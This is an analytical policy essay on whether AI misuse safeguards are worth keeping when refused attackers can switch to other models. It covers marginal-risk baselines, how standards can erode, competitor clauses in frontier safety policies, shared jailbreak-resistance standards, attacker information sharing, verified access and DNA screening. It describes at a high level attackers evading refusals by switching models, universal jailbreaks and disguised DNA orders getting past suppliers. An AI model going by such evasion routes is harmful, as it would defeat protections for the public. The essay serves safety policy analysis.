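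### Where the comparison with counterterrorism fails

Switching is much easier with AI. A hijacker who turned to kidnapping needed a new plan, new skills and a place to hide a hostage, whereas a refused user can paste the same request into another company's chat window and keep the rest of the plan. A refusal also uses up hardly any of the attacker's resources, so it produces little of the resource effect that can reduce a group's other attacks. Both differences suggest that s will be higher than it was for hijackers, at least when a comparable model is available.

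The developer of a hosted model can also log every refused request, which gives it records that airport researchers never had. These logs could give a much better estimate of b than anyone has for metal detectors, but they can't be used to estimate s when people switch to an open-weight model on their own computers.

Foreign airports that lacked metal detectors in 1973 installed them later, and hijackers then lost those airports as alternatives. Developers can't take back an open-weight model in the same way, because anyone can copy it. It also doesn't help much if one hosting company refuses a customer, because several companies often host the same model, as *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found for the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that researchers know less about how to protect open-weight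 models than hosted ones.

Finally, AI changes too fast for the methods that economists used on terrorism. Hijacking and kidnapping changed little between 1968 and 1988, so Enders and Sandler could compare about 84 quarters of data. For AI, a lag of three months covers only one quarter, and r may have changed before researchers have a second observation. Experts have also underestimated the pace of change. Most participants in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

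## Should safeguards on one model depend on the others?

A developer may doubt that refusing attackers is worthwhile if they can switch to another model. Safeguards also turn away honest users, such as a nursing student who asks how a nerve agent affects the body. Some researchers therefore want developers to judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of other available models and tools. Others fear that if every developer reasons this way, safeguards will weaken everywhere.

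### The case for judging marginal risk

This way of judging AI models became prominent in the debate over open-weight models. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a framework for assessing how much risk these models add compared with closed models and non-AI sources.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies the same idea to testing, recommending that developers test a release most intensively if it exceeds the best closed models. If a release only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get, the added risk is minimal. But most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with these baselines.

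The burden on honest users is easier to justify when displacement is low. Take the safeguard from the earlier worked example, which prevents 9 successful attacks with its own model, and suppose it also wrongly refuses 10,000 honest requests:

| Displacement ratio, weighted by harm | Attacks prevented overall | Honest requests refused per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1,100 |
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 1,900 |
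| 0.95 | 0.45 | 22,000 |

So the case against safeguards on a single model is strong only if the ratio is close to 1, and nobody has shown that it is. The case also depends on how much harm the attack would do. Refusing 22,000 honest requests might be justified to prevent an epidemic, but not to prevent a defaced website.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favours marginal risk, though only for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks. It recommends measuring the absolute increase in harm rather than the percentage increase, because 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 per cent more deaths from shark attacks. It leaves open whether the baseline should include competitors' models, which is a large part of the dispute.

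### How standards can fall step by step

Developers currently choose their own baselines for judging a new model's risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some use human performance or an earlier state of the world, and others use their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline includes every model already on the market, each dangerous release makes the next one look less dangerous. Total risk can then rise without anyone noticing, which the paper calls a "boiling frog" dynamic.

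Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack, and all of them use whichever model has the weakest safeguards. Companies A and B both start with safeguards that would let 10 of the 100 attacks succeed. Each company allows itself to replace its model with a new one if the new one would let through at most 2 more attacks than the weakest model available at the time.

| Release | A lets through | B lets through | Increase over the weakest model | Increase since the start |
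|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| B's second model | 10 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| A's second model | 14 | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| B's third model | 14 | 16 | 2 | 6 |
| A's third model | 18 | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| B's fourth model | 18 | 20 | 2 | 10 |

Every release passes its company's review, yet successful attacks double from 10 to 20 a year. If both companies had kept the original 10 as their baseline, A's second model would have failed its review.

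Companies have reasons to use such an allowance, because refusals annoy customers and monitoring takes computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

A stricter rule would require each new model to be at least as safe as those already available, as European transport regulation does for new systems. That would have kept the number of attacks in the example at 10. But it would also let every company weaken its safeguards to the level of the least careful one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparisons with every available model because poorly protected models are already widespread. It still accepts comparisons with standard tools such as internet search.

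Marginal risk can mislead developers even when each calculates it correctly. In the earlier example of five equally good models, if attackers know all five and only one is unguarded, each of the other four developers can show that its safeguard prevents nothing. All four might therefore remove their safeguards, even though safeguards on all five models would prevent every attack. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns of a similar outcome, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

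An AI developer seldom bears the loss when someone misuses its model, so it has less reason to pay for safeguards than did the owners of the two towers, who bought too much protection.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competition weakens caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race based their choices partly on their opponent's earlier actions, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The participants' choices could not lead to real lawsuits or deaths, so the experiment shows a plausible tendency but doesn't measure how strong it is in real companies.

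Standards can also slip when developers aren't comparing themselves with rivals. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that each model generation released without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to defend. But a run of safe releases is weak evidence of safety if catastrophes are rare. If each release carried a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, ten releases would still have an 82 per cent chance of passing without one.

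Older industries often avoid these problems with absolute limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the example of British nuclear power, where regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable. That limit applies to each plant, however risky the others are. AI developers can't yet estimate the probability of harm nearly as well, so they mostly use capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model can do certain dangerous things.

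### What current policies say about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

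Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The clause's last condition would prevent the sequence in the table, where each company sets its safeguards below the weakest on the market, but it would not stop OpenAI from lowering its own to just above that level. The condition about overall risk depends on displacement. Weaker safeguards would add no harm if every attacker had already moved to the rival's model, but they would if some attackers never switch. OpenAI would therefore need an estimate of how many attackers switch, and no company has published one.

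The clause may change. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied it and linked to the April 2025 update.

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it says this has not happened yet.

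The change affects some safeguards more than others. Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its current safeguards meant to stop its models from helping people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. The policy gives it more freedom with future models that could automate AI research.

If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high, it has to publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, its board and an independent oversight trust must both approve the risk report. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a large absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other models.

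Anthropic's specific commitments about competitors mostly call for stronger safeguards. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will match or exceed their protection. Anthropic makes no similar commitment for a close race against careless rivals, where the pressure to lower standards is greatest. It does say it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

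*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay giving its author's personal views, notes that earlier versions of the policy already let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The research organisation GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about this than to keep promises the company would break. But it also worries, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

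Outsiders have less to check in Google DeepMind's policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that version 3.0 lets the company use "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" to justify releasing a model. Google DeepMind assesses risk "holistically" and specifies no method, so outsiders can't tell how large an increase it would accept.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks each developer to decide whether its own model's risks are acceptable. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the code and a California law, OpenAI does not release a model until the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable.

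This should limit how far OpenAI can use the competitor clause in its other framework, because a careless rival doesn't make OpenAI's own risk acceptable. But OpenAI also decides what counts as acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company it examined below 25 per cent on defining acceptable risk in terms outsiders can verify.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic use fixed baselines for some dangers. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices in making known biological or chemical weapons with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses as its baseline a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A careless release in 2026 can't shift either baseline, so fixed baselines prevent the gradual drift shown in the table. But they can't show whether refusing someone today prevents any harm. It makes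 sense to use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, and marginal risk to decide which safeguards are worth their drawbacks.

### Common minimum standards

FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard that applies the same test to every company, so one company's weak safeguards do not lower the requirement for the others. Timm and colleagues explain that a model should resist known or easily discovered jailbreaks from a defined set when someone asks for help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Companies can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several developers already use. The standard seems achievable, since FAR.AI's own tests found no universal jailbreaks for two of the four companies' flagship models.

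Meeting a safeguard standard would not make a model secure, and attackers could still switch to open-weight models or to companies that ignore the standard. How widely the standard applies therefore matters as much as how strict it is.

Voluntary standards are unlikely to cover everyone. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks by November 2025, but many of the measures are voluntary, and companies have not consistently kept earlier voluntary promises. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of someone misusing a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing.

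OpenAI has also called for common rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises its argument that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. The proposal is less relevant to misuse than it sounds, because the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. It also doesn't specify what a company would have to do to pass.

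Both companies have recently held back without such rules, which shows that competition does not always prevent restraint. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage. But both companies are near the front of the field, and in the race experiment the players who had fallen behind took more risks.

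### Sharing information about attackers

An attacker banned by one company can open an account with another, which may not know about the ban. Suppose an attacker tries five companies, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of recognising and banning them. The chance that all five do so is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. If a warning from any one company led all five to ban the attacker, the chance of all five banning the attacker would rise to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent.

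The calculation assumes that the companies can tell when they are dealing with the same person. An attacker with a new name, a stolen payment card and a different internet connection may defeat the system. Mistakes would also spread from one company to the others. If each company wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 honest users, up to 5 in 1,000 could lose access to all five models. Companies would therefore need to check one another's warnings and let people appeal.

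Companies can also share attackers' methods, which raises fewer privacy problems. Some techniques in FAR.AI's tests worked across several models and kinds of harm, so a warning from one developer could help others fix the same weakness. FAR.AI privately gave the affected companies full transcripts. Anthropic (2026) describes an October 2024 plan to share threat intelligence rapidly with partners.

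The evidence that sharing works comes mainly from individual cases, such as the Kenyan influence campaign that Anthropic found after a tip from OpenAI. No public study shows how many attackers such tips stop, or how many then move to a company outside the arrangement or to an open-weight model on their own computers. Keeping the list of participating companies secret might help a little, as hiding transmitters in cars helped against thieves.

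### Verified access for sensitive work

Under verified access, a company checks who customers are and what they want to do, then relaxes some safeguards for those it trusts. In 2024, Anthropic described a plan to assess both a partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the work. Its current policy also allows exemptions from some filters for trusted users.

The main advantage of exempting verified users from a safeguard is that honest users get fewer wrong refusals. If a safeguard wrongly refuses 10,000 requests a year and 8,000 of them come from people the company could verify, exempting those people leaves 2,000 wrong refusals. The safeguard's net effect on attacks stays the same, provided that no attackers get verified. With fewer wrong refusals overall, the company can apply stricter filters to everyone else.

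Verification does not stop refused attackers from using another model, and it creates new ways to misuse the guarded one. Attackers can steal a trusted user's login or pose as a legitimate organisation, and an employee of a real laboratory could misuse the access. Companies can reduce these risks by continuing to monitor trusted users and by giving them only the capabilities they need, so that a cybersecurity firm, for example, would not get help with viruses that infect people.

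Some honest users will not qualify for verified access. An independent researcher or a student at a little-known university may find it hard to prove who they are, and people in countries where a company does not offer its service can't apply. The research platform that sent blocked requests to one of Anthropic's competitors shows that such users may switch models as readily as attackers do. No published trial compares misuse with and without verified access, so the main argument for it is that it makes strict safeguards more tolerable.

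### DNA orders and software flaws

Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses, because they apply at a later step in the attack. A company that makes synthetic DNA can check whether an order matches a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. Someone who designed the order with an unguarded model, or from a textbook, faces the same checks.

Attackers can still look for a DNA supplier that does not screen orders. They might also disguise an order, split it among several companies or make the DNA themselves. As with AI models, one easily found exception can undo much of the benefit. But a supplier has to make and deliver a physical product, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model. Governments can inspect suppliers and require them to keep records of deliveries, even if some operate abroad.

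Existing screening has been easy to get around. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. They tested evasion, not whether screening deters real attackers, but the result suggests that better checks at existing suppliers matter as much as recruiting new ones. The forecasts that Williams and colleagues collected combined compulsory screening with strict rules for AI models, so they don't show how much screening alone would achieve.

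Screening also covers only attacks that need synthetic DNA. It would not have stopped Aum Shinrikyo from making sarin, and a group that gives up on biological weapons can still build a bomb.

Fixing software flaws plays a similar role in cybersecurity. Once a flaw is fixed on a computer, no model can help an attacker exploit it there. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI can help defenders find and fix weaknesses before offensive abilities become widely available. OpenAI benefits from this argument because it sells the models defenders would use, but the reasoning matches the earlier calculation of what a delay is worth.

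A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry demonstrated this by using an open-weight model to turn Firefox's published fixes into a working attack before users had received them. Developers therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and getting it onto users' computers, for instance through automatic updates.

Attackers can also move to unfixed flaws or to the many old devices that no longer get updates. Others will send misleading emails or rent DDoS attacks, which don't require a software flaw in the target. The amount of displacement depends on how many such weaknesses remain, and OpenAI lists insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance as problems that have persisted for decades.
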